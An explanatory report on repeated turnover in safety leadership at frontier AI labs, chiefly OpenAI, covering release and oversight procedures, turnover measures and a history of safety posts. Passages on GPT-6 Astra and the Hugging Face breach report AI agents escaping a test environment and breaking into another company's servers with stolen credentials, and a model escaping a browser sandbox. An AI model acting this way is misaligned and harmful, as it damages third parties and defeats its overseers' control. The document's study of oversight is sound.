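# Repeated turnover in safety leadership at AI labs: effects on the risk function, signals and remedies

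## What a lab's risk function does, and what counts as turnover in its leadership

The few companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are usually called frontier labs. They employ people to find out how dangerous a new model is and, if necessary, to delay or stop its release. A lab's risk function consists of those people, the rules they work under and the decisions they have a right to make. A safety leader is anyone who heads some part of it, whatever their job title. At some labs these posts have changed hands every year or so, through resignations, dismissals and reorganisations. How much this turnover matters depends on which decisions the leaders actually make. Its measured frequency also depends on which changes one counts as turnover.

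Most of the rules are in a safety framework, a published document that lists the dangerous capabilities a lab tests for and what the lab must do when a model has them. Anthropic issued its first one in September 2023. These frameworks began as voluntary policies, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes them as a foundation for later law in California, New York and the European Union. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, written for the Californian and European rules, and kept its older one as the basis for its internal practice (OpenAI, 2026).

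The frameworks change quickly. Anthropic's has had nine versions, including the latest revision in July, and five of them came between February and July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its own (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A new safety leader may well inherit a different framework from the one their predecessor started with.

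### One release, step by step

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows the usual sequence. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test whether models can help make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or speed up AI research itself. Each ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High would significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while a model at Critical would open an unprecedented route to such harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Models that reach High need safeguards before release, and those that reach Critical also need them during development.

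Automated tests come first, and they run on every model the framework covers. Scores set in advance suggest when a threshold may be near. Experts then investigate further where the results call for it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes both steps. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws, but its training data might have included those flaws, so staff assembled 20 more recent ones. While working on these, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also tested it on a hardened browser, and it built an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer.

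At any lab, I think a safety leader's judgement matters most at this stage, because OpenAI treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

 

Someone has to decide how hard to try to draw out a model's abilities in testing, and when to distrust a low score. Everyone later in the release process relies on the results. Labs also have to make this kind of judgement before they consider a release. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's account in Constantin, the company had underestimated what it could do.

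Staff then write up the findings. A Capabilities Report gives the test results and anything that should affect how readers interpret them. If the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report sets out the ways severe harm could occur, which safeguard addresses each one, how well each safeguard works and what risk remains. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues for doing this paperwork earlier, with structured safety documentation required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues.

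Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from several departments. The group approves the accounts of how harm might happen, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, and can ask for deeper tests. It also has the final say on whether the framework covers a doubtful case. It can only make recommendations about the release. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes that decision and may accept the remaining risk. They may also act without the group, which under the framework has no ability to "filibuster". The same executives appoint the group's members and chair.

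The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above them. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* made it an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon machine-learning professor. The OpenAI Foundation says the committee's remit covers all of OpenAI, including the for-profit company. The board can reverse a release decision. It can also demand further reports, but it relies heavily on briefings from the executives whose decisions it reviews.

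A safety leader at OpenAI exercises judgement at the testing, writing and review stages, including about timing, but has no veto over release. The framework requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks, continued smaller work under stricter controls, and restarted a large training run on 28 August with new safety requirements. On 1 September it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient, and it released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, also describes a blocking alignment evaluation that a model must go through before internal use. Such an evaluation can hold a model back without anyone having to object, though someone still has to set the pass mark.

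Anthropic gives one safety leader more formal power. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then jointly decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. The officer's listed duties include approving such decisions. The two appear to share a veto, though the procedures contain no rule for resolving a disagreement between them. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report when the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to risks other developers already create.

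Anthropic also commits to maintaining the officer's post, but the governance commitments set no term of office and provide no deputy. If the post were vacant, Anthropic would be missing one of two required approvals, while OpenAI's chief executive could proceed as before.

### The three lines of defence

Banks and many other companies divide risk management into three lines of defence. The people who build and sell a product are the first line and manage its risks. Risk managers and compliance staff are the second line, and they support, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management, examines the work of the other two lines and reports to the board.

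Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, proposed who would fill these roles at an AI lab. Research leads and product managers would be the builders and report to an executive such as the chief technology officer. A chief risk officer would lead the checking, with help from the lawyers. A head of internal audit would serve the board's audit committee, whose part-time members otherwise depend on what executives choose to tell them. Schuett found no public sign in 2022 that the medium-sized research labs had adopted this scheme. The big technology companies had internal auditors, but they often neglected AI's risks to society.

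Safety leaders fit this scheme awkwardly because their teams often both build and check. For example, a team may train a model to refuse dangerous requests and then help judge whether the refusals are good enough. Schuett observed that technical safety and policy teams rarely saw themselves as responsible for risk management, and thought labs should arguably avoid giving them the checking role. OpenAI's framework nevertheless has the head of its safety organisation help oversee the rules. When such a leader leaves, the lab may lose a builder and a checker at once.

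Critics cited by Schuett say that checkers can drift towards the attitudes of the profit-seekers around them, often lack the expertise to challenge the builders, and may see only what the builders show them. They also say that sharing responsibility among several people leaves nobody truly responsible. The scheme is widely used, but there is little evidence in its favour. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors, 75% of respondents familiar with the scheme said their organisation followed it, yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The closest evidence came from research on audit alone, such as a small survey of 37 audit heads at multinational companies in Germany, in which managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, though the survey did not measure whether risk had actually fallen.

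Internal audit is still useful here because an auditor who reports to the board could tell it that a checking post had stood empty through a release, which neither the executives nor the remaining staff have much reason to volunteer. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, makes the general case for such a unit but concedes that senior management can capture it and that its quality depends on the people in it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses what auditors should cover, how much technical access they need, whether to employ auditors or bring them in from outside, and how often they should report.

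Labs also use outside reviewers. Anthropic has committed to commissioning a third-party review of its procedural compliance about once a year. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes placing assessors from four organisations, including the evaluator METR, in the company's offices. Schuett regards external audits as a complement to internal audits, since outsiders may lack context and usually see a company only at intervals.

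### Kinds of turnover

Turnover in a post is a change in who holds it. The simplest cases are resignation, where the holder chooses to leave the company, and dismissal, where the company removes them. Outsiders cannot always tell which has happened, because a company can let someone it wants to remove announce a resignation.

In a reassignment, the holder gives up the post but stays at the company, perhaps as a researcher or an adviser. The lab's headcount does not change, and the lab may not announce the move. A lab can also abolish the post, often by dividing the team beneath it among other managers. The facts can then be in dispute. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes both a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026 and OpenAI's reply that the team remained. A useful test is whether one identifiable person is still responsible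 for the same duties.

A vacancy can start with any of these events and lasts until the post has a permanent holder again, so appointing an acting head does not end it.

Ordinary staff attrition differs from leadership turnover because it doesn't change who has the authority to decide. A team can lose a third of its engineers and testers under a head who stays for years, which may damage the work badly but leaves that authority with the same person. Planned rotation does transfer authority, but on a timetable. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve one-year terms, with reappointment possible for continuity, and the company expects the chair to rotate. Rotation differs from the other cases because everyone knows in advance that the change is coming, the lab can prepare a successor, and the post survives.

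### Counting it

Three figures describe the history of a post. Average tenure is the total time holders spent in the post divided by the number of holders. The vacant share is the fraction of the observed period when the post had no permanent holder. The number of handovers is how many times the duties passed from one holder to another, with or without a gap between them.

Suppose a lab has a head of dangerous-capability testing, and an observer follows the post for 36 months. The first head, A, starts on the first day and resigns at the end of month 10. The post is then empty for three months. B holds it from month 14 to month 22, then moves to a research job in the same company, and C takes over immediately. At the end of month 30, the lab abolishes the post and divides its duties between two research managers.

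The three holders served 10, 9 and 8 months, an average of 9. If the six months after the post was abolished count as vacant, it was empty for 9 of the 36 months, or 25%. The three handovers were from A to B, from B to C, and from C to the two managers.

Another observer might count only people who left the company. B's move is then not counted, and months 14 to 30 become a single spell of 17 months, which raises average tenure to 13.5 months. An observer might also stop counting when the post ceases to exist. The vacancy is then 3 months out of 30, and C's handover to the managers is not counted. The two choices are independent, so there are four possible records of the same events.

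| Reassignments | Abolition of the post | Average tenure | Share of time vacant | Handovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted | Counted | 9 months | 25% | 3 |
| Counted | Left out | 9 months | 10% | 2 |
| Left out | Counted | 13.5 months | 25% | 2 |
| Left out | Left out | 13.5 months | 10% | 1 |

Leaving out abolished posts can mislead. If the lab had closed the post on the day A resigned, this method would show no vacancy and no handovers. Counting the abolition would show one handover and a post vacant for 72% of the period. But counting every month after abolition as vacant can also mislead, if the managers who took over the duties carry them out properly. It is safer to report the abolition separately and say who took over the work.

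The figures have other limits. A post with planned one-year terms would show three holders, an average tenure of 12 months and two handovers over the same period, similar to the invented lab's record, even though nothing had gone wrong. Including the unfinished term of a holder still in office at the end of the period lowers the average. With only three holders, one long or short stay also changes the average considerably.

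The vacant share also doesn't measure what the lab decided while the post was empty. The three-month gap between A and B is only 8% of 36 months, but Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a lab on that schedule could prepare an entire report during the gap. At OpenAI, sixteen days passed between the announcement that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold and the model's release.

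## Who has led safety at OpenAI, post by post, 2023 to 2026

Between July 2023 and December 2026, thirteen people filled nine posts leading some part of OpenAI's risk function or a team close to it. As far as is publicly known, only Saachi Jain, who runs safety systems, still holds hers. Some dates below are approximate because OpenAI often gave none.

| Post | Holder | In post | How it ended | What followed | Who first made it public |
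|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety | Dave Willner | Until July 2023 | Resigned | Division split into three teams | Willner |
| Superalignment | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | 2023 to May 2024 | Both resigned | Team dissolved | The two leaders |
| AGI Readiness | Miles Brundage | Until October 2024 | Resigned | Team dissolved | Brundage |
| Mission Alignment | Joshua Achiam | September 2024 to early 2026 | Moved to a new post | Team dissolved | Press |
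| Chief futurist | Joshua Achiam | Early 2026 to 24 July 2026 | Resigned | No successor named | Achiam |
| Safety systems | Lilian Weng | Until 2024 | Left OpenAI in November 2024 | Heidecke took over | Weng |
| Safety systems | Johannes Heidecke | 2024 to July 2026 | Left OpenAI | Jain took over as interim head | Press |
| Safety systems | Saachi Jain | Since July 2026 | Still in post | | Press |
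| Preparedness | Aleksander Mądry | December 2023 to July 2024 | Moved to research | Quiñonero Candela took over | Press |
| Preparedness | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 to March 2025 | Moved to a product team | Work spread over several teams | Himself, three weeks later |
| Safety Advisory Group chair | Sandhini Agarwal | From about February 2025 | End of term not public; left OpenAI in July 2026 | No successor named | |
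| Preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro | Early 2026 to about July 2026 | Moved to a new brief | Work divided by subject (OpenAI disputes that the team ended) | Press |
| Ethics | Chloé Bakalar | Under a year, to August 2026 | Left OpenAI | No successor named | Press |

Journalists were the first to report the end of five of these tenures. Most of the people who resigned in 2023 and 2024 announced it themselves, while internal moves tended to become public later or through leaks. OpenAI has announced appointments more readily than departures. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly named the heads of Mission Alignment in 2024 and Preparedness in 2026.

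### The teams that no longer exist

Dave Willner ran trust and safety, the division that dealt with misuse of OpenAI's products, until he resigned in July 2023. He wrote on LinkedIn that, after a conference for people in his profession, he had decided to work with smaller companies and spend more time with his children. OpenAI told The Verge that it was looking for a "technically-skilled lead" to replace him, according to a copy of the report on Techyes.

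OpenAI never appointed a successor to Willner. By December 2023 it had given up the search and replaced the trust and safety division with three teams, according to a report by The Information summarised in Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023). Safety Systems would work on deploying models safely. Preparedness would assess the dangers of new models. Superalignment would work on alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend) for systems more capable than people. Together, the teams had a much wider brief than Willner's, so none of their leaders was really his successor.

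The OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike led the Superalignment team. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Sutskever founded a new lab, Safe Superintelligence. Leike said publicly that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for some time, until they reached what he called a breaking point. He accused OpenAI of neglecting safety culture in favour of "shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). The team never received all the computing power OpenAI had promised it.

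Later that month, after a round of departures, OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee. Its first members included Altman, several other directors and five senior staff: Mądry, Weng, the alignment lead John Schulman, the security head Matt Knight and the chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. Of the five, only Knight and Pachocki still had the same or similar jobs by April 2025, as Obsolete, a Substack newsletter on AI and capitalism, pointed out. Schulman had left for Anthropic in August 2024. Altman had left the committee by September 2024, and OpenAI declined to comment on why.

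Ordinary staff were leaving too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 16 people remained of the roughly 30 who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He thought those who left had each given up independently. This is one former insider's estimate, but it suggests that new heads in this period were taking over smaller teams.

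Miles Brundage, senior adviser for AGI readiness, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at OpenAI. His team had studied whether OpenAI and the wider world were ready for AGI, and he wrote in his farewell statement that no frontier lab was ready. One reason he gave for leaving was the limits on what he could publish. OpenAI broke up the team. Brundage said part of it would move under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, but he did not say where the rest would go, Fortune noted that month.

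Altman had meanwhile created another team, Mission Alignment, to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. He put Joshua Achiam in charge of it on 25 September 2024, and it lasted about 16 months. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam "chief futurist". The news was public by 12 February 2026, the date of *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as 'Chief Futurist'* (Panda, 2026), but the change had happened some weeks earlier. OpenAI called it a routine reorganisation and said the staff were continuing similar work. Achiam wrote in a blog post that in the new role he would study how AI will change the world.

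It is unclear how much authority Achiam's old job carried. Lü (2026), in *OpenAI's chief futurist announces his departure*, a Chinese-language report for the business outlet Yicai, states that Achiam lost a right to review products before launch when he moved. Data Phoenix describes a more modest role, in which the team explained the mission to staff and the public and checked that the company's internal operations were consistent with it. If Data Phoenix is right, dissolving the team removed an internal critic but did not remove a step from the release process.

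Achiam announced his resignation from OpenAI in July 2026, after almost nine years. He said there was no specific cause and that he had thought about leaving for a long time. Now that the world knew what AI could become, he felt he could pursue the same mission outside a lab.

### Preparedness before the summer of 2026

The head of Preparedness was responsible for testing models for catastrophic dangers, which makes the post the closest to the release decisions described in the previous section. The team dates from late 2023, when OpenAI introduced the first version of its Preparedness Framework, and its first head was Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Mądry to work on AI reasoning without announcing it, and The Information broke the story. Days later, US senators wrote to Altman about safety at the company, though nothing public links the letter to Mądry's move.

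One former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. This is a single anonymous opinion, and Weng was running safety systems at the same time. But if it is even partly right, Mądry's transfer mattered more than his continuous employment at OpenAI would suggest.

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, while Tejal Patwardhan, a 2020 Harvard graduate, managed the team from day to day. Candela stayed in the post for about eight months. In mid-April 2025 he wrote on LinkedIn that three weeks earlier he had become an intern on a team building healthcare applications. He explained that he had been a manager since 2009, had not committed any code for 11 years and wanted to build things again. OpenAI told Obsolete that Candela had worked closely on the next version of the framework and would "probably" stay involved in some capacity.

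OpenAI did not name a new head. A spokesperson said that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that the company had consolidated "all governance" under the Safety Advisory Group. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, had chaired the group for about two months. The spokesperson said that in practice she ran all of the governance work, including decisions on which safeguards a model needed.

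OpenAI said that one-year terms would combine continuity with fresh perspectives, and a committee keeps some of its knowledge when one member leaves. But outsiders could no longer tell who was responsible, because the revised framework did not name the group's members. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so compartmentalised that the employee could never tell what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept the promise or who was working on it.

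On the day of Candela's LinkedIn post, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model. The company's duty to publish a report depended on that classification, so someone had to make the judgement while OpenAI had no head of Preparedness. There is no evidence that a head of Preparedness would have decided otherwise.

OpenAI later brought the post back, after most of a year without a head of Preparedness. Altman announced on X in early 2026 that the company had hired Dylan Scandinaro for the role, to prepare for and reduce severe risks. Scandinaro was still in the post in July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

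Agarwal's one-year term as chair would have ended around February 2026, but OpenAI permits reappointment, and she may have remained chair until she left the company in July 2026. No public source names the next chair, so outsiders do not know who led the group when it considered the first model to reach the Critical threshold.

### Safety systems, ethics and the dates of July 2026

The safety systems post was steadier for its first two and a half years. Lilian Weng led the team until 2024, left OpenAI that November and later joined Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Johannes Heidecke, at OpenAI since 2021, succeeded her. His teams worked on how models behave, reward systems built from written rules, and tests for dangerous capabilities. At a lower level, Andrea Vallone, who led research on mental health and safety, also left, about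 a year after Brundage, according to Gizmodo's timeline.

The managers above Heidecke changed as well. Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps 'Spud' AI Model* that Altman gave up direct oversight of the safety and security teams in March 2026 to concentrate on raising capital and building data centres. If *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, an Intelligibberish blog post relaying the same story, is correct, safety then went to the chief research officer, Mark Chen.

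Heidecke's exit became public on Friday 10 July 2026, when WIRED reported on internal memos. Chen told staff that OpenAI was merging its safety and research organisations under Mia Glaese, with Jain as interim head of safety systems while the company looked for a permanent one. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports Chen's explanation that safety work should have an earlier and more direct part in decisions about models and launches. Chen also told WIRED that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety harder to coordinate. Heidecke's reasons for leaving are not public. Gizmodo joked about how often the post falls empty, but conceded that there was no direct evidence for a more sinister explanation.

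Reports from that month disagree about who left when, mainly because two safety departures came within days of each other. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*, gives 24 July as the last day of an unnamed "top safety and policy" executive. This must be Achiam, though a reader could easily take it to mean Heidecke. Achiam had announced on 7 July, California time, that he would leave at the end of the month, and Chang's article appeared on 9 July, the day before WIRED's. Since Chang attributes the 24 July date to OpenAI, it is the firmest one available. Gizmodo's remark that Achiam had resigned "four days ago" refers to the announcement.

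WIRED gave no last day for Heidecke, and OpenAI has not published one. One sentence in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) seems to place both exits in the second week of August, but the article later puts both before Bakalar's. Fortune (2026) also places Heidecke's departure in July. The only firm date is 10 July, when the public learned of it.

Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in August after less than a year. The Financial Times first reported her departure, and Tom's Guide relayed the report on 11 August in *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*. Her reasons are not public, and OpenAI has not publicly given a specific explanation.

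Her departure was one of several executive exits before a planned stock-market listing. The chief revenue officer and the former chief operating officer both announced their exits in the same week, and the head of applications had stepped down in July for health reasons. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, presented the changes as a shift in corporate focus. One anonymous source told Axios that they were an overdue removal of underperforming leaders, but that remark was about the executives as a group, so it is poor evidence about any one safety leader. The other departures do make it harder to argue that OpenAI was singling out safety, and some of these people would probably have left anyway.

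### The Hugging Face breach and the August dispute

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment. They reached the open internet and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers, apparently to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. The company also warned more than 100 institutions about rogue agents. On 20 August, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* that OpenAI was slowing the development and release of new models over security and alignment concerns.

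Nothing public shows that Heidecke left because of the breach or that the reorganisation caused it, although his departure became public less than three weeks before OpenAI disclosed the breach. OpenAI admitted that it had underestimated the model, and safety leaders are there to get such judgements right, but the people in post at the time had been there for months or years. The turnover more plausibly hampered the response to the breach, OpenAI's most serious known incident, which the company had to handle with an interim head of safety systems and, within weeks, a reorganised Preparedness function.

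What happened to OpenAI's Preparedness team is in dispute. In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and assigned its work to senior staff in existing teams, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risk. The company called the change "streamlining", according to *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026).

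OpenAI rejected the main claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin on 18 August. The spokesperson said the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, "our head of safety". OpenAI had not previously named the executive in charge of this work. Constantin had based an article on the Financial Times story without first asking OpenAI for comment, and admitted this was a mistake. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

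Both sides agree that different senior people are responsible for different kinds of catastrophic risk, that these people sit in existing teams, and that the testing continues. Nobody appears to have lost a job, although Scandinaro's responsibilities changed. The two sides disagree about whether people organised this way are still a team.

Constantin's original objection was that no single team now sees the whole picture. OpenAI's answer is partly convincing, since Jain can see all of it, and on 1 September the company applied the same framework to rate GPT-6 Astra as Critical. But Jain also runs the rest of safety systems. Catastrophic risk had been one person's whole job until August, when it became part of the job of someone who had started as a stand-in about three weeks earlier. I think the post of head of Preparedness had lapsed, whatever the team is called.

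OpenAI's spokesperson had described a very similar structure once before, in April 2025, when Candela had left and several teams shared the work. The company hired a head again about ten months later. It may do so once more, but seems not to have done so by early December 2026. It also seems not to have appointed a permanent head of safety systems by then, unless the spokesperson's description of Jain as "head of safety" meant that the search had ended.

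### A resignation and three dismissals

David Robinson resigned that autumn after three and a half years at OpenAI. He had led transparency work on the safety team, including the safety reports for 12 launches. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported the resignation on 3 October, the day The Atlantic published Robinson's essay explaining it.

Robinson objects to OpenAI's habits more than to any particular decision. He writes that the company "has thrived by trial and error", as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). A company can release an ordinary product, see what goes wrong and fix it, but Robinson thinks this will fail once AI agents act on their own. He treats the Hugging Face breach as typical of the industry's approach. He asks readers to imagine agents that behave like ransomware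 gangs, never sleep and lock up hospitals' systems, with much of the harm done before anyone notices the problem.

David Robinson wants labs to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, where overlapping safeguards stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. He also calls for a new science of controlling autonomous systems, and he doubts that new rules and laws would be enough. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarises his complaint: the rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. A week later he told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the culture at OpenAI "is broken".

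OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Some recent decisions supported this. In the preceding weeks, the company had cancelled a model because of safety problems found in testing and paused training of its most advanced models. The risk function could still stop a release after losing several of its leaders. Robinson's claim is harder to test because it concerns how people work under pressure, but Robinson wrote the reports for 12 launches and was unusually well placed to observe this.

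At about the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They made this public on Thursday 8 October by posting a letter they had sent to the company's leadership and safety oversight bodies. In a statement the next day, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), OpenAI said it had parted ways with them "last week", which puts the dismissals between about 28 September and 4 October. Some accounts mistakenly give the date of the statement, 9 October, as the date of the dismissals.

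The company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what the information was or who had received it.

The researchers give a different account in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face breach for the company. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term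 corporate interests.

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a rule on confidential information while doing safety work in good faith, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people who make trouble. Without the investigation's findings or the messages to METR, outsiders cannot tell how serious the breach was. The letter's wider complaint doesn't depend on the answer. The three feared that OpenAI's statements about their dismissals, inside and outside the company, had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

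They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. OpenAI did so on 16 November, when it announced its first embedded assessors, including METR. The published protocols cover employees' discussions with assessors and the handling of disputes, which is roughly where Korbak's case went wrong. OpenAI may well have planned this before the letter, so the letter may not have been the cause.

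None of the three appears to have headed a team, so their dismissals do not count as leadership turnover. Robinson is a borderline case because he led an area of work, but it is unclear whether OpenAI intended to fill his post again.

### The three measures applied

The figures below give the average tenure, the share of time vacant and the number of handovers for Preparedness and safety systems, the two posts with several known holders. They cover the 36 months from December 2023 to November 2026, use whole months, and count the month of a change as part of the departing holder's tenure. They assume that Scandinaro started in February 2026.

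On the stricter reading, Preparedness had three heads. Mądry and Candela each served eight months and Scandinaro served six, an average of 7.3. The post was vacant for the other 14 months, or 39% of the period. The duties changed hands four times: from Mądry to Candela, then to Agarwal's group and several teams, then to Scandinaro, and then to the subject leads under Jain. If Scandinaro started a month earlier or later, the vacant share would change by about three percentage points.

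One could interpret the record more favorably to OpenAI by counting Agarwal as the holder between Candela and Scandinaro, and Jain as the holder since August. The post would then have had five holders and no vacancy.

Weng and Heidecke together led safety systems for 32 months, an average of 16 months each. It is unclear when in 2024 Heidecke took over from Weng, but the date does not affect the average. If Weng was already in charge before December 2023, the true average is higher. It is also unclear whether Jain is still interim head. If she had become permanent head by 18 August, the vacancy lasted less than six weeks.

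| Post and reading | Average tenure | Share of time vacant | Handovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness, only named heads count | 7.3 months | 39% | 4 |
| Preparedness, Agarwal and Jain also count | 7.2 months | 0% | 4 |
| Safety systems, Jain still interim | 16 months | 11% | 2 |
| Safety systems, Jain permanent by 18 August | About 12 months | Under 4% | 2 |

The dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded Preparedness therefore matters a lot for the vacant share but hardly affects the other two measures. Either way, responsibility for catastrophic risk has stayed with one person for about seven months at a time, which is shorter than the one-year terms OpenAI chose for its rotating committee.

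Counting only people who left the company would miss all the turnover at Preparedness, because Mądry, Candela and Scandinaro each moved to other work inside OpenAI. Safety systems would look like the unstable post, because Weng and Heidecke both left the company.

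## Departures at other labs, and the problem of a fair comparison

OpenAI's record is the best documented, but not necessarily the worst. Other AI companies have also lost safety leaders or closed safety teams since 2020, while some leaders have stayed in their jobs for years. The table lists the main known cases. It includes Jacob Coxon, who didn't lead a team, because that resignation drew a very large audience.

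| Company | Who | Role | When | Stated reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Timnit Gebru | Co-lead of Ethical AI | December 2020 | Disputed: a resignation according to Google, a dismissal according to Gebru | Marian Croak took over a wider group in February 2021 |
| Google | Margaret Mitchell | Co-lead of Ethical AI | February 2021 | Dismissed for breaking conduct and security rules, according to Google | As above |
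| Microsoft | Ethics and society team | Helped product teams apply AI principles | March 2023 | Company-wide layoffs | Team closed, a separate policy office remained |
| Meta | Responsible AI team | Studied harms from Meta's AI | November 2023 | Reorganisation | Most staff moved to generative AI products |
| Anthropic | Sam McCandlish | Responsible Scaling Officer | October 2024 | Internal handover | Jared Kaplan took over |
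| xAI | Three safety staff | Included the head of product safety | Around January 2026 | None | Not public |
| Anthropic | Mrinank Sharma | Head of Safeguards Research | 9 February 2026 | Difficulty of acting on one's values | No successor named |
| Anthropic | Jacob Coxon | Researcher | 8 September 2026 | Labs racing towards superintelligence | Not a leadership post |

### Anthropic

Sharma's resignation letter, often cited as a protest against Anthropic, is vague in its complaint. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes Sharma on how hard it is to let values govern actions, and notes that he did not say exactly why he was leaving. According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, Sharma also worried about several connected crises besides AI, felt constant pressure to set aside what mattered most, and planned to study poetry. Neither article mentions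 a model or a decision that he objected to.

Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, was much more direct. He accused both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety before speed where the two conflict.

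Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer decides with the chief executive whether a risk assessment is adequate. The post has changed hands once. McCandlish, a co-founder, held it for roughly the first year of the policy. Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, took over in October 2024, and McCandlish stayed on as chief technology officer. Kaplan still seems to be the officer, though the evidence is thin. NeuronFeed's undated profile, *Jared Kaplan*, lists him in the role, but the governance section of Anthropic's July 2026 policy doesn't name anyone. If he still holds the post, he has served for just over two years, more than twice as long as any head of Preparedness at OpenAI.

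That stability has a drawback, because a co-founder who is supposed to check the business's risks also helps control the business. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing for a stock-market listing, reports that a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust can still elect a majority of the board. A co-founder with a share in that voting bloc is unlikely to quit in anger, and other executives would struggle to remove him.

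### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google lost both leaders of its Ethical AI team, Gebru and Mitchell, within three months. Gebru had co-written a paper on the dangers of large language models, and managers wanted her and her Google co-authors to withdraw it or remove their names. When she set conditions for staying, Google replied that it accepted her resignation. Gebru says the company fired her. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company. Croak, an engineering vice-president, took charge of Google's responsible AI work that month.

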